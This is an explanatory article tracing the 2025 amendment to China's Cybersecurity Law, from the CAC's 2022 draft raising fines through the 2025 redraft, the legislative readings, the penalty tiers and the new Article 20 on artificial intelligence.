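# The 2025 amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law: drafting and adoption

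## The 2016 law and the 2022 proposal to raise its penalties

The Cybersecurity Law is China's basic law on network security. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the permanent body that passes most Chinese laws, adopted it on November 7, 2016, and it took effect on June 1, 2017. The Standing Committee amended it for the first time on October 28, 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The legislature added the amendment's new article on artificial intelligence only between the bill's two readings that autumn. The amendment process began with a narrower aim in September 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, proposed raising the law's fines, in some cases from 100,000 yuan to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's yearly turnover.

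### Duties and fines in the 2016 law

Most of the law's duties fall on "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, according to the *Translation* (2018) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The lawyers Gong, Luo and Che, in *China to Toughen Penalties for Cybersecurity Breaches*, read the definition as wide enough to cover most information systems in China. Both a factory with an office network and a social media platform are operators.

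Every operator has to write internal security rules, name a person responsible for security, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and back up and encrypt important data. It must also have an emergency plan and report security incidents. Operators that provide internet access, phone lines, publishing or messaging have to check their users' real identities. All operators must give technical help to the police and state security organs, and delete prohibited content as soon as they find it.

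The law sets stricter duties for operators of critical information infrastructure, which means networks and systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport whose failure or data loss could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. These operators must have a dedicated security body, background checks on staff in key posts, and a security assessment at least once a year. Their purchases of network products that might affect national security must pass a government security review. Personal information and "important data" that they collect in mainland China must stay there unless the export passes a security assessment.

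The 2016 law set modest fines. When an operator neglected its basic security duties, the authorities first warned it and ordered it to correct the failing. They could fine it only if it refused or if harm followed. The fine was 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (the upper figure was about $14,500 in 2022) for the operator and 5,000 to 50,000 yuan for the manager directly responsible. For critical infrastructure, the ranges were 100,000 to 1 million yuan for the operator and 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the manager. Other breaches had their own ranges, such as 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for installing malicious programs or failing to check identities. A few fines were multiples of the offender's unlawful gains or of a purchase price, but none depended on the size of the company.

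### The CAC and the route to an amendment

The CAC, which set out to change these figures, is an unusual regulator because it is also a Communist Party office. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council, China's central government, set up in May 2011 to clean up online content. In 2014 that office merged with the general office of a Party leading group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping, and in 2018 the Party raised the group to a commission. The merged office issues rules and fines companies as the CAC, and serves the Party as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A 2018 State Council notice described it as a single institution with two nameplates and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee.

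The 2016 law had strengthened this office. According to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the law confirmed an earlier State Council decision that made the CAC the main regulator of online content. It also made the CAC coordinator of cybersecurity work across the government, alongside the telecommunications regulator and the police. The CAC would therefore help impose the heavier penalties it proposed in 2022.

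A Chinese regulator may draft an amendment to a law and collect comments on it, but only the legislature can pass it. *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025), an entry on NPC Observer, a website that tracks the NPC, lists the steps for this amendment. The principal drafters were the CAC, under its Party name, and the Legislative Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee's professional drafting staff. The CAC held public consultations in 2022 and 2025. The Standing Committee put the amendment on its legislative plans for 2024 and 2025, its Council of Chairpersons submitted the bill, and the full Standing Committee considered it at two sessions before the president promulgated it.

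After a first reading, the legislature normally runs its own consultation. For the 2025 amendment this lasted 30 days, according to MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025). Between readings, the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee revises the bill and reports on what it changed and why. Some revisions mainly change emphasis. DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)* (2016) records that, when the original law was in draft, some Standing Committee members wanted the provision on a national cybersecurity strategy moved up to the general principles to mark its importance. The final text includes it there. That law took three readings between June 2015 and November 2016 and passed by 154 votes to none, with one abstention.

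### Why the law looked out of step after 2021

In 2021 the legislature passed two more laws that overlap with the Cybersecurity Law. The Data Security Law governs the handling of data in general, and the Personal Information Protection Law governs data about individuals. Both carry heavier penalties than the 2016 law. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious violation can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover.

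Because the laws overlapped, the same violation could carry very different maximum fines. An operator of critical infrastructure that sent important data abroad without the required assessment faced a fine of up to 500,000 yuan under the Cybersecurity Law, but up to 10 million yuan in serious cases under the Data Security Law. There was a similar gap for personal information. Duan, Cai and Jin, of the law firm Han Kun, note that before November 2021 the authorities had mainly punished privacy violations under the Cybersecurity Law. From that month, a second law covered the same violations with a far higher maximum fine.

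The third change of 2021 was a substantial revision of the Administrative Penalty Law, the general statute on fines and other official sanctions. One resulting sanction was the public reprimand, or "notice of criticism", which the Cybersecurity Law lacked. Linklaters' *China proposes to amend the Cybersecurity Law* describes this as a gap in the CAC's powers.

The CAC's draft both fixed conflicts between statutes and raised penalties. The conflicts concerned data exports and personal information, and a cross-reference could resolve them. Raising the penalty for failing the basic duty to keep a network secure was a policy choice, made in response to the objection that 100,000 yuan looked trivial beside what a company risked for mishandling personal data. Lawyers tended to attribute both problems to the 2016 law's age. Gong and colleagues wrote that the severe penalties of the two newer laws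 had made it outdated, and China Briefing's *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments* reports the same complaint in 2025.

### The draft of September 2022

The draft is dated September 12, 2022, and *Cyberspace Administration of China, Decision on Amending the «PRC Cybersecurity Law»* (Mok, 2022) gives that as the day of issue. The CAC made it public on September 14, as Caixin's *Cyberspace Watchdog Proposes Tougher Penalties for Data Breaches* (2022) reported, and different accounts use one date or the other. Comments closed on September 29, which gave the public 15 days, half the standard period for the CAC's own regulations.

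The CAC said it wanted to coordinate the law with newer ones, according to Reuters' *China looks to increase penalties under its cybersecurity law*. The explanation published with the draft named the three laws of 2021 and set out four changes, which are reproduced in *数据合规时事速递* (2022), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Global Law Office. The CAC wanted to adjust the penalties for general breaches of network security, based on how the law had worked so far, and to strengthen liability for critical infrastructure, which it called the nerve centre of economic and social life. It also proposed to merge and adjust the penalties on online content, and to replace the law's own penalties on personal information with a reference to other legislation. All the amendments were to the chapter on legal liability. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cybersecurity Law Exposure Draft Released*, found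 no new compliance duties in the draft.

For most breaches, the draft used a single three-step scale of penalties. An operator would first receive an order to correct the problem, with a warning or a notice of criticism. If it refused to comply, or if the case was serious, the authorities could fine it up to 1 million yuan, suspend its business, close its website or revoke its licences. For "particularly serious" cases, which only authorities at provincial level or above could decide, the fine ranged from 1 million to 50 million yuan, or up to 5% of the previous year's turnover.

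| Violation | Fine in the 2016 law (yuan) | Fine in the 2022 draft (yuan) | Highest fine in particularly serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security duties, ordinary operators | 10,000 to 100,000 | Up to 1 million | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| Basic security duties, critical infrastructure | 100,000 to 1 million | Up to 1 million | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| Critical infrastructure using products that had not passed security review | 1 to 10 times the purchase price | 1 to 10 times the price, or up to 5% of turnover | No separate step |
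| Critical infrastructure storing or sending data abroad unlawfully | 50,000 to 500,000 | Left to other laws | 10 million yuan (Data Security Law); 50 million yuan or 5% (Personal Information Protection Law) |
| Failing to remove users' prohibited content | 100,000 to 500,000 | Up to 1 million | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| Publishing prohibited content | Left to other laws | Left to other laws; up to 1 million where none applies | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover where no other law applies |
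| Breaches of personal information rights | 1 to 10 times unlawful gains, or up to 1 million if none | Left to other laws | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover (Personal Information Protection Law) |

For the highest tier of penalties, the 2022 proposal capped fines at 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover and gave no rule for choosing between them. Five percent of turnover exceeds 50 million yuan once a company takes in more than 1 billion yuan a year, so the percentage mattered most to large companies. The CAC dropped the percentage in its 2025 redraft and set lower fixed ceilings.

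For general network security, the draft merged four penalty articles into one and raised the ordinary maximum fine for neglecting basic duties tenfold. It also extended personal fines for neglecting those duties from the manager in charge to "other directly responsible" staff, and set them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Global Law Office warned that employees in security and data departments were now more likely to be fined. In particularly serious cases, the personal fine ranged from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and the authorities could also temporarily bar the person from serving as a director, supervisor or senior manager of related companies, or from holding key posts in network security and operations.

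The draft also introduced a penalty for selling critical network equipment or specialised security products without the required certification or testing, which the 2016 law had not penalised. Both Global Law Office and Dong and colleagues say the draft also made it newly punishable to breach the duty to assist the police. That looks like a mistake, because Article 69 of the 2016 law already set a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for refusing such help.

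For critical infrastructure operators, the draft kept the ordinary maximum fine at 1 million yuan and removed the 100,000 yuan minimum. The 2016 law had punished breaches of these operators' basic duties only with correction orders, warnings and fines. The draft added notices of criticism, suspension of business, closure of websites and loss of licences, the same scale that applied to everyone else. Fines rose most in the 50 million yuan tier and for using products that had not passed a security review. Under the 2016 law, a company that bought a cheap but unreviewed component risked a fine of at most ten times its price. Under the draft it risked a fine of 5% of its turnover, although the fine for the individuals responsible stayed at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

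Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Brief Comments On Draft Amendment Of China's Cybersecurity Law* (2022) called the 5% level unprecedented, which was true of this law but not of Chinese data law as a whole. The firm's more practical concern was that the existing provisions did not make clear who counted as an operator of critical infrastructure. Companies mostly found out when a regulator notified them, and the firm advised them to assess their own status and raise the question with the authorities before then.

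**Illegal content.** The draft would have doubled the maximum fine for platforms that failed to stop prohibited posts and made them subject to the new top tier of penalties. It would also have penalized failure to run a system for complaints about online content. The 2016 law bans people from publishing a long list of material, from incitement to subversion and separatism to false information that disrupts the economic or social order, but it left the punishment to other statutes. The draft kept that reference and allowed the authorities to apply the full three-step scale where no other law set a penalty. This went beyond coordination with the laws of 2021, because it would have let regulators fine speech that no other statute punished.

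The draft also raised fines for setting up websites or chat groups for criminal purposes. The maximum fine for an individual rose from 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, or from 500,000 to 1 million yuan in more serious cases. The maximum detention stayed at 15 days.

The 2022 draft removed the law's own fines for collecting personal information without consent, leaking it or refusing to delete it, and referred instead to "relevant laws and administrative regulations". In practice that meant mainly the Personal Information Protection Law, so the change would have raised the maximum fine for a company without unlawful gains from 1 million yuan to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.

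### Reactions in 2022

Chinese academics quoted in the press approved of the proposal. Cao (2022) reported in *Cybersecurity law violators to face heavier penalties* that Zuo Xiaodong, a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, thought the existing law did little to deter internet giants because they faced fines similar in size to those for small companies. Zuo also favoured the job bans, arguing that poor security often comes from employers who do not take it seriously. Wang Sixin, a law professor at the Communication University of China, pointed out that the European Union already used fines based on revenue.

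In *China Solicits Opinions on Amendment to Cybersecurity Law*, China Briefing expected the change to affect small companies most. The CAC had fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in July 2022 under all three data laws, but China Briefing considered that case an outlier and thought most future cases would probably involve smaller firms. This is compatible with Zuo's view, because a fine based on a percentage of turnover rises with a company's size, as Zuo wanted, while raising the flat ceiling from 100,000 to 1 million yuan is a much bigger threat to a small business than to Didi.

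Linklaters saw the draft as part of the CAC's shift from writing rules to enforcing them. The CAC had fined Didi in July, gained a separate enforcement bureau in August, and published draft procedures for its enforcement work on September 8. Linklaters' article on those procedures, *Cyberspace Administration of China enhances its enforcement power*, mentions a common impression in the market that the regulator lacked the staff and means to enforce its growing body of rules.

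DigiChina examined the two September drafts together and was more troubled. The draft procedures added protections for companies under investigation. The CAC would exclude illegally obtained evidence, offer hearings in more kinds of cases, and impose no more than one fine for the same violation even if it broke several laws, which is useful when three statutes overlap. But the CAC was selective, leaving out the Administrative Penalty Law's normal two-year time limit on punishment, the rule that whoever chairs a hearing must not have investigated the case, and the duty to publish decisions of social importance. The CAC had withheld the full Didi decision, citing national security.

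DigiChina traced the problem to the CAC's double status. Because the CAC and its local offices answer to the Party, they are not legally "administrative organs," and the Administrative Penalty Law does not appear to bind them where they choose not to follow it. It was also unclear whether a company could sue them. DigiChina found no case against the central CAC, and the few against local offices were inconsistent. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's internet office was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but the Shanghai office seems not to have disputed its standing as a defendant in a case the following year. Compensation was just as uncertain, because Chinese law provides it for injury caused by administrative organs and the CAC's rules did not mention it.

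## The March 2025 redraft and the first reading in September

After comments on the 2022 draft closed, the CAC published no new version for two and a half years. On September 7, 2023, during that gap, the NPC Standing Committee released its five-year legislative plan for the term ending in 2028. The plan listed the Cybersecurity Law amendment among 79 projects in Category I, the highest of three categories. NPC Observer describes the categories as descending in priority, or readiness, and notes that such plans need the approval of the Party's central leadership.

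The amendment was also in the annual plans for 2024 and 2025. The Standing Committee's chairpersons approved the 2024 plan in principle in December 2023 and revised it the following April, and they followed the same schedule for the 2025 plan a year later. NPC Observer marks two early listings of the original law, in 2012 and 2014, as "backup", but not the amendment's listings. The Standing Committee therefore probably meant to take up the bill in 2024, but it did not. In March 2025, its work report to the full NPC again listed the Cybersecurity Law among the laws to revise, as iChongqing (2025), a local news site, reported. The CAC released its new draft later that month.

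Neither the CAC nor the legislature seems to have given a public reason for the delay. China Briefing says only that the CAC spent the interval refining the wider data rules, which led to the Regulations on Network Data Security Management, in force from January 1, 2025. Settling those rules before returning to the older law would have made sense, but no official source confirms that this was the plan.

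### The March 2025 draft

The CAC published its second draft on March 28, 2025, and took comments until April 27, a comment period about twice as long as in 2022. Like the first draft, it changed only the chapter on legal liability. According to Meng's *Revised CSL Draft*, regulators also began that year's enforcement campaign on personal information on March 28, covering areas including mobile apps and smart devices.

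The main change was to grade fines by the consequences of a violation. The 2022 draft had reserved its highest fines for "particularly serious" cases. The new draft gave examples of what would count as serious: a large data leak, or the loss of some or all of the main functions of critical information infrastructure. Meng, a lawyer at Global Law Office, sets out the fines for neglecting network security duties as follows.

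| Consequence | Ordinary operator (yuan) | Critical infrastructure operator (yuan) | Individuals responsible (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 10,000 to 50,000, optional | 50,000 to 100,000 | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to network security | 50,000 to 500,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Serious, such as a large data leak or partial loss of infrastructure functions | 500,000 to 2 million | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
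| Particularly serious, such as loss of the infrastructure's main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

In the two upper tiers the authorities could also suspend the business, close its website or app, and revoke its licences.

The March draft let the authorities fine companies immediately for failings that caused no harm, whereas under the 2016 law they had to wait for a company to refuse an order. This was a bigger change than the small fines suggest. Mayer Brown's *China Finalises Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) treats it as a notable feature of the adopted law, which kept the provision from the March draft. For critical infrastructure operators, the range of fines for refusing to correct a failing or causing limited harm remained the same as it had been since 2017. Their fines increased only for failings that caused either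 no harm or a great deal of harm.

Law firms disagree about whether an ordinary company could face the 10 million yuan maximum. DLA Piper (2025), writing about the adopted law, gives the ceiling as 2 million yuan for ordinary operators and 10 million for critical infrastructure operators. Fangda Partners, a Chinese firm, thinks a massive data breach could cost an organisation up to 10 million. The adopted article uses the same amounts as the March draft, and both upper tiers apply to both kinds of operator in the translation given in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The article lists large data leaks in the 2 million yuan tier, which supports DLA Piper's figure for most leaks. But it introduces its examples with "such as", so a regulator could place an exceptionally damaging leak in the top tier.

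### The end of the turnover fine

The CAC removed the fine of 5% of turnover from every provision that had contained it in 2022. It replaced the fine with a fixed maximum of 10 million yuan for neglected security duties and for failures to remove prohibited content. For critical infrastructure operators using products that had not passed a security review, it restored the 2016 law's fine of one to ten times the purchase price. China Briefing lists that multiple as an increase, but Mayer Brown's *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025) correctly describes the fine as unchanged. Meng's list of penalties and the adopted penalty article also omit the 2022 draft's temporary bans on holding senior posts.

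The CAC does not appear to have explained why it dropped the 5% fine. Its stated aim, according to Hunton's *China Regulator Proposes Amendments to Cybersecurity Law* (2025), was again to harmonise the law with the three statutes of 2021. That aim cannot fully explain the change, because the 2022 draft shared it and included the fine. The drafts differed because the CAC took a different law as its model for each. Duan and colleagues had traced the 2022 ceiling to Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, while Mayer Brown connects the 2025 ceiling with the 10 million yuan maximum in the Data Security Law.

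The redraft dropped what Zuo Xiaodong had wanted in 2022, a fine that would hurt a large internet company as much as a small one. Under a fixed ceiling, the maximum fine becomes a smaller share of revenue as a company grows. A fine of 2 million yuan is a tenth of revenue for a business with a yearly turnover of 20 million yuan.

### One data leak under three sets of rules

Suppose an ordinary company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan neglects its basic security duties and a large amount of data leaks as a result. Under the 2016 law, the leak itself counts as harm, so the authorities can fine the company up to 100,000 yuan without waiting for it to ignore an order. Penalty guidelines from the Beijing police list data leaks among the grounds for moving from a warning to a fine.

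| Rules | Company fine (yuan) | Highest fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 law | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 2022 draft, serious case | Up to 1 million | 0.01% |
| 2022 draft, particularly serious case | 1 million to 50 million, or up to 5% of turnover (500 million) | 5% |
| 2025 scheme, serious consequences | 500,000 to 2 million | 0.02% |
| 2025 scheme, particularly serious consequences | 2 million to 10 million | 0.1% |

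For this company, the maximum fine under the 2025 scheme is 20 times that under the 2016 law, but 1/250 of what the 2022 draft would have allowed in a particularly serious case. Even if a regulator put the leak in the top tier, the fine could not exceed 10 million yuan, or 1/50 of the 2022 figure. A fine of that size would have little effect on a company this large, but suspending its business or revoking a licence would certainly affect it.

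If the leaked data included personal information, the Personal Information Protection Law may also apply, and its 5% maximum for serious violations would be 500 million yuan in this case. A company that leaks its customers' records is therefore in much the same position as under the 2022 draft. The CAC's decision to drop the percentage matters most for incidents that involve no personal information, such as the theft of industrial data or an attack that shuts down a service.

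### Equipment, content and referrals to other laws

The 2022 draft had already proposed to punish the sale of critical network equipment and specialised security products that lacked the required certification or testing, under the general scale of fines, which went up to 50 million yuan. The March draft gave the offence a separate article with much smaller fines. The authorities would confiscate the seller's unlawful gains and impose a fine of one to three times that amount, or of 30,000 to 100,000 yuan if there were no gains. The CAC and other departments decide which products need certification and publish a catalogue of them, as SESEC's *China Seeks Public Opinions on the Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Law* explains. SESEC, a European standards project in China, thought foreign companies were unlikely to count as critical infrastructure operators but could be affected as suppliers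 to them. A critical infrastructure operator caught using an unreviewed product would now have to remove the risk to national security as well as stop using the product.

Another new article, Article 64, extended the two upper tiers to some other violations if they caused equally grave results. One group concerned malicious programs and security flaws in network products. The other probably concerned security testing and the publication of information about vulnerabilities, since the corresponding provision in the adopted law cites the article on those subjects. SESEC describes the second group as hacking and data theft, but it seems to have looked up the article by its old number, and the new articles had shifted the numbering by one.

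The draft still raised the maximum fine for platforms, but by less than the 2022 draft had proposed. An operator that failed to stop prohibited content, delete it, keep records or report it faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in ordinary cases, up to 2 million in serious ones and up to 10 million in particularly serious ones. The previous maximum was 500,000 yuan. Meng saw a shift from direct penalties on content towards better internal controls at platforms, but that reading is hard to reconcile with a twentyfold increase in the maximum fine for content failures.

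The redraft was narrower on people who publish prohibited material. In 2022 the CAC proposed a power to fine them where no other statute set a penalty. According to China Briefing, the new Article 71 instead left the offence to other rules, such as those on internet information services, and the adopted article also sets no penalty of its own. Article 71 also referred breaches of personal information rights to the Personal Information Protection Law, and unlawful storage or transfer of data abroad by critical infrastructure operators to the legislation on data exports. The 5% fine therefore remained in the amendment only through its reference to the Personal Information Protection Law, which already contained it.

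### Leniency for minor or corrected violations

The 2022 draft had nothing comparable to the March draft's Article 72, which told the authorities when to go easy on a company. Hunton lists three situations:

- The operator removes or reduces the harm that its violation caused.
- The violation is minor, the operator corrects it in time, and no harm results.
- It is a first violation with minor harm, and the operator corrects it in time.

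Depending on the case, the authorities could reduce or waive the penalty. The draft also required them to write benchmarks for using this discretion.

SESEC pointed out that the draft did not define a minor violation or minor harm, or make clear who would assess severity or how much penalties should be reduced. Local penalty guidelines may answer some of these questions. Fangda Partners notes that regulators in Beijing and Shanghai already had detailed guidelines under the old law, and expects them to issue new versions. The firm also sees a practical benefit in reduced penalties, since a company that has leaked the data of a few employees has less to fear from reporting it.

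Much of the clause repeated what the Administrative Penalty Law already provided for all authorities, and the adopted version refers to that law instead. Repeating it could still matter for the CAC. DigiChina had argued in 2022 that the CAC, as a Party office, might not be bound by the general law. A leniency rule inside the Cybersecurity Law gives companies a better argument that the CAC must follow it, although the clause does not settle whether they could take the CAC to court if it refused.

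### The first reading

In April 2025 the legislature announced that the amendment would have its first reading that year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature to review cybersecurity law amendment in September* (2025). On August 26 the Council of Chairpersons, which sets the Standing Committee's agenda, placed its own bill before the session of September 8 to 12. The proposed agenda included 16 bills, more than at any earlier session of the five-year term, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2025).

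Wang Ruihe, a deputy director of the Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the bill when the Standing Committee took it up on September 8. According to China Daily's *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (2025), he said that cybersecurity risks had become more prominent, with frequent intrusions, attacks and illegal information online, so the legislature needed to coordinate the law with newer legislation, improve its rules on liability and raise some penalties. SESEC, drawing on a notice on the CAC's website, reports that the drafters had separated serious from particularly serious consequences, raised the fines in line with the Data Security Law, and based the changes on illegal content partly on recent enforcement practice. Xinhua, the state news agency, also stressed alignment with other laws and different liability for different violations in *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity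 law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025).

The explanation, as these outlets reported it, did not mention the turnover fine, which had been absent from the text for more than five months. MLex described the bill as mirroring the regulator's March draft, and China Daily's figures support this. Fines for grave failures at critical infrastructure operators ranged from 500,000 to 10 million yuan, and individuals could be fined up to 1 million. The top tier for content failures was again 2 million to 10 million yuan, and violations involving data exports still fell under the other two data laws.

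The leniency clause also remained, possibly with a change. China Daily says operators could receive lighter treatment if evidence shows they were not at fault, a ground that is not among the three Hunton found in the March draft. The newspaper does not mention first violations, but it may have listed only some of the grounds.

The legislature published the bill for comment until October 11. The bill did not yet have an article on artificial intelligence. Neither China Daily nor Xinhua mentioned the subject in September, and on October 24 the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee recommended adding a provision on it, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the committee's report. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025), published a day earlier, called the AI provisions new. After the first reading, SESEC wrote that China's national AI strategy had helped make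 the revision inevitable, but its summary of the official explanation does not mention AI.

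## The second reading, the article on AI, and adoption in October 2025

After the first reading, the Legislative Affairs Commission sent the bill to provincial legislatures, central departments, research institutions, some NPC deputies and "grassroots legislative contact points", which gather local views on bills. The Constitution and Law Committee reviewed the text article by article on September 28 and considered it again on October 15. Its report, translated by Geopolitechs, is dated October 24, the first day of the session at which the Standing Committee took up the bill again.

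Officials from the CAC, the agency behind the earlier drafts, attended the September meeting and so could comment as the committee began its revisions. The public consultation was still open then, so comments submitted in its last days could influence only the October meeting. The committee considered the bill "relatively mature" and recommended that the Standing Committee adopt it at the October session.

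### Four changes and who asked for them

The committee grouped its main changes under four headings. It described the kinds of people who had asked for each change, but gave no names or numbers. Some Standing Committee members wanted the law to reflect Xi Jinping's thinking on building China into a "cyber power". Some members, along with local authorities and members of the public, wanted it to respond to the rapid spread of AI by supporting innovation, building infrastructure and guarding against risks. Some members also wanted it to fit more closely with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. Some members, government departments and members of the public asked for heavier penalties. The first three changes extended the amendment beyond the chapter on legal liability for the first time.

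Wang Xiang, the spokesperson of the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the same four changes to the press on October 23. According to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), he said that the bill revised the liability rules through a "small incision", a narrow amendment aimed at particular problems, and also met the needs of AI governance and development. He called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new round of scientific and industrial change. He described the planned article as a "provision of principle", meaning that it would set a direction and leave the detail to other rules.

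Wang also said that AI brought risks unseen in the past and that China should follow Xi's directives to keep firm control of it, according to a summary by the research firm China Policy, *rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*. He linked new technologies such as AI to fresh cybersecurity challenges and frequent cybercrime, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). He cites no particular incident in either account. China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, double the figure six months earlier, according to Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025).

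The Party's Central Committee closed a four-day meeting on the day of Wang's press conference. It adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan that called for work on basic AI theory, a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and stronger AI governance through laws and ethical rules. *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (CISTEC, 2025), an analysis from a Japanese centre on trade controls, treats the amendment as putting those recommendations into concrete form. The two texts overlap closely, but the committee reviewing the amendment met on October 15, five days before the Party meeting opened, so both texts more likely drew on the same existing policy.

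### Party leadership and "cyber power"

The new Article 3 requires cybersecurity work to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party, plan for development and security together, and help build China into a cyber power. The work must also follow the "holistic" approach to national security, Xi's doctrine that national security covers economic, technological and social risks as well as military ones. The Chinese term for cyber power, *wangluo qiangguo*, has no settled English equivalent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it as "cyber powerhouse" and lists "cyber superpower" and "network powerhouse" among the alternatives.

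In the *Legal Daily* commentary *以良法善治筑牢网络安全“法治基座”*, Li and Chen (2026) write that the goal of building a cyber power had never appeared in a Chinese law before. In their view, this article of the law turns policy language into the will of the state. It changes little about who runs cybersecurity, because the CAC was already the office of a Party commission.

Other laws that the Standing Committee passed at the same session contain a similar clause. *October 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, explains that the laws on village and urban residents' committees also require those bodies to uphold the Party's leadership (Changhao, 2025).

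### Article 20, clause by clause

Changhao calls the new Article 20 China's first statutory provision on AI governance. Its first paragraph is a single sentence that gives the state five tasks.

The state is to support research into the basic theory of AI and the development of key technologies, with algorithms the only example given. It is also to build infrastructure, including training data and computing power. Wang's summary on October 23 had mentioned only "AI infrastructure", while the committee's report a day later named both components. By listing training data as infrastructure, the drafters treated it as something the state should help provide, much like data centres.

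The third task is to improve ethical norms for AI. "Improve" implies that norms already exist, but the article does not identify them or assign anyone to write new ones. The state must also strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, along with safety supervision. English versions of this clause differ because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The article sets no test for which AI systems need monitoring and does not assign the job to a particular agency. The amendment also does not define artificial intelligence. The last task is to promote the application and healthy development of AI.

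Under the second paragraph of Article 20, the state supports new ways of managing cybersecurity and the use of AI and other new technologies to improve protection. Most of this dates from 2016, when the second paragraph of Article 18 provided for state support of new management methods and "new network technologies" for the same purpose. The amendment deleted that paragraph, moved its content into Article 20 and replaced the reference to network technologies with one to AI and other new technologies.

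### How the wording changed in the final days

The AI article that the Standing Committee adopted on October 28 differs from the version the committee had recommended four days earlier. CCTV News reported Wang's summary of the earlier version in Chinese, and *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin, 2026) quotes the first paragraph of the final version.

| Subject | Wording of October 23 and 24 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
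| Risk | Strengthen monitoring and assessment of safety risks | Strengthen monitoring and assessment of risks |
| Supervision | "Innovate and strengthen" AI safety supervision | Strengthen safety supervision |
| Purpose | Promote the healthy development of AI | Promote the application and healthy development of AI |
| AI as a security tool | Absent from the recommended text | Separate second paragraph |

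These are changes of emphasis. The earlier wording encouraged new forms of supervision designed for AI, while the final text provides only for stronger supervision, though the difference is slight in a sentence about AI. Adding "application" gives more weight to using the technology. The verb "innovate" still appears in the article's second paragraph, where it applies to cybersecurity management. One guess is that the drafters were simply tidying the text when they brought in the old paragraph.

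The official reason for the new wording is unclear. NPC Observer lists a further report, dated October 27, on suggestions for revising the bill, so the changes probably came out of the Standing Committee's discussions during the session. The Maritime Law changed in the same way that week, when lawmakers asked for more flexible countermeasures against foreign states and the drafters altered a phrase shortly before the vote. After the cybersecurity vote, an official of the Legislative Affairs Commission told reporters in a written reply that the AI provisions "actively responded to" practical needs. China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025) describes the reply but reports no comment from the official on the wording.

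Both versions are in circulation. Geopolitechs' introduction to its translation quotes the October 24 wording as the text of the amended law, but the adopted wording appears further down the same page.

### An article without a penalty

Article 20 places no duty on companies. It is in the law's second chapter, which LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) translates as "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity". The neighbouring articles, on technical standards, public funding, education and training, also mostly set tasks for the state. Each revised penalty article cites the duties it enforces, and none cites Article 20. A company therefore cannot be fined under Article 20 for developing an AI model carelessly, though it may break other parts of the law, such as the duty to protect its network.

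The public had no formal chance to comment on the wording of the AI article. According to the committee, members of the public had asked for something on AI, but the bill published for comment contained no such article. Wang announced the article's contents on October 23, and it became law five days later. This haste probably did little harm, because the article is a statement of principle with no sanction attached. The late changes to the penalties affect companies more directly.

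### The late changes to penalties

The clearest late increase in penalties was for selling critical network equipment or specialised security products without the required certification or testing. CISTEC notes that the official catalogue covers four types of equipment, including routers, switches and servers, and 34 types of security product, including firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The March 2025 draft had set the fine at one to three times the seller's unlawful gains, or within a fixed range if there were none.

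In October, the Constitution and Law Committee recommended higher fines and added the power to suspend the seller's business or revoke its licences in serious cases. The adopted Article 63 sets the fine at 20,000 to 100,000 yuan if the gains are below 100,000 yuan, and at one to five times the gains if they are 100,000 yuan or more.

| Seller's unlawful gains (yuan) | Fine in the March 2025 draft (yuan) | Fine in the adopted law (yuan) |
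|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 to 100,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 20,000 to 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million to 3 million | 1 million to 5 million |

Compared with the March draft, the maximum fine is two-thirds higher for a seller with gains of 1 million yuan but a third lower for one with gains of 50,000 yuan. The new power to revoke a business licence in serious cases may matter more to an established supplier than either change.

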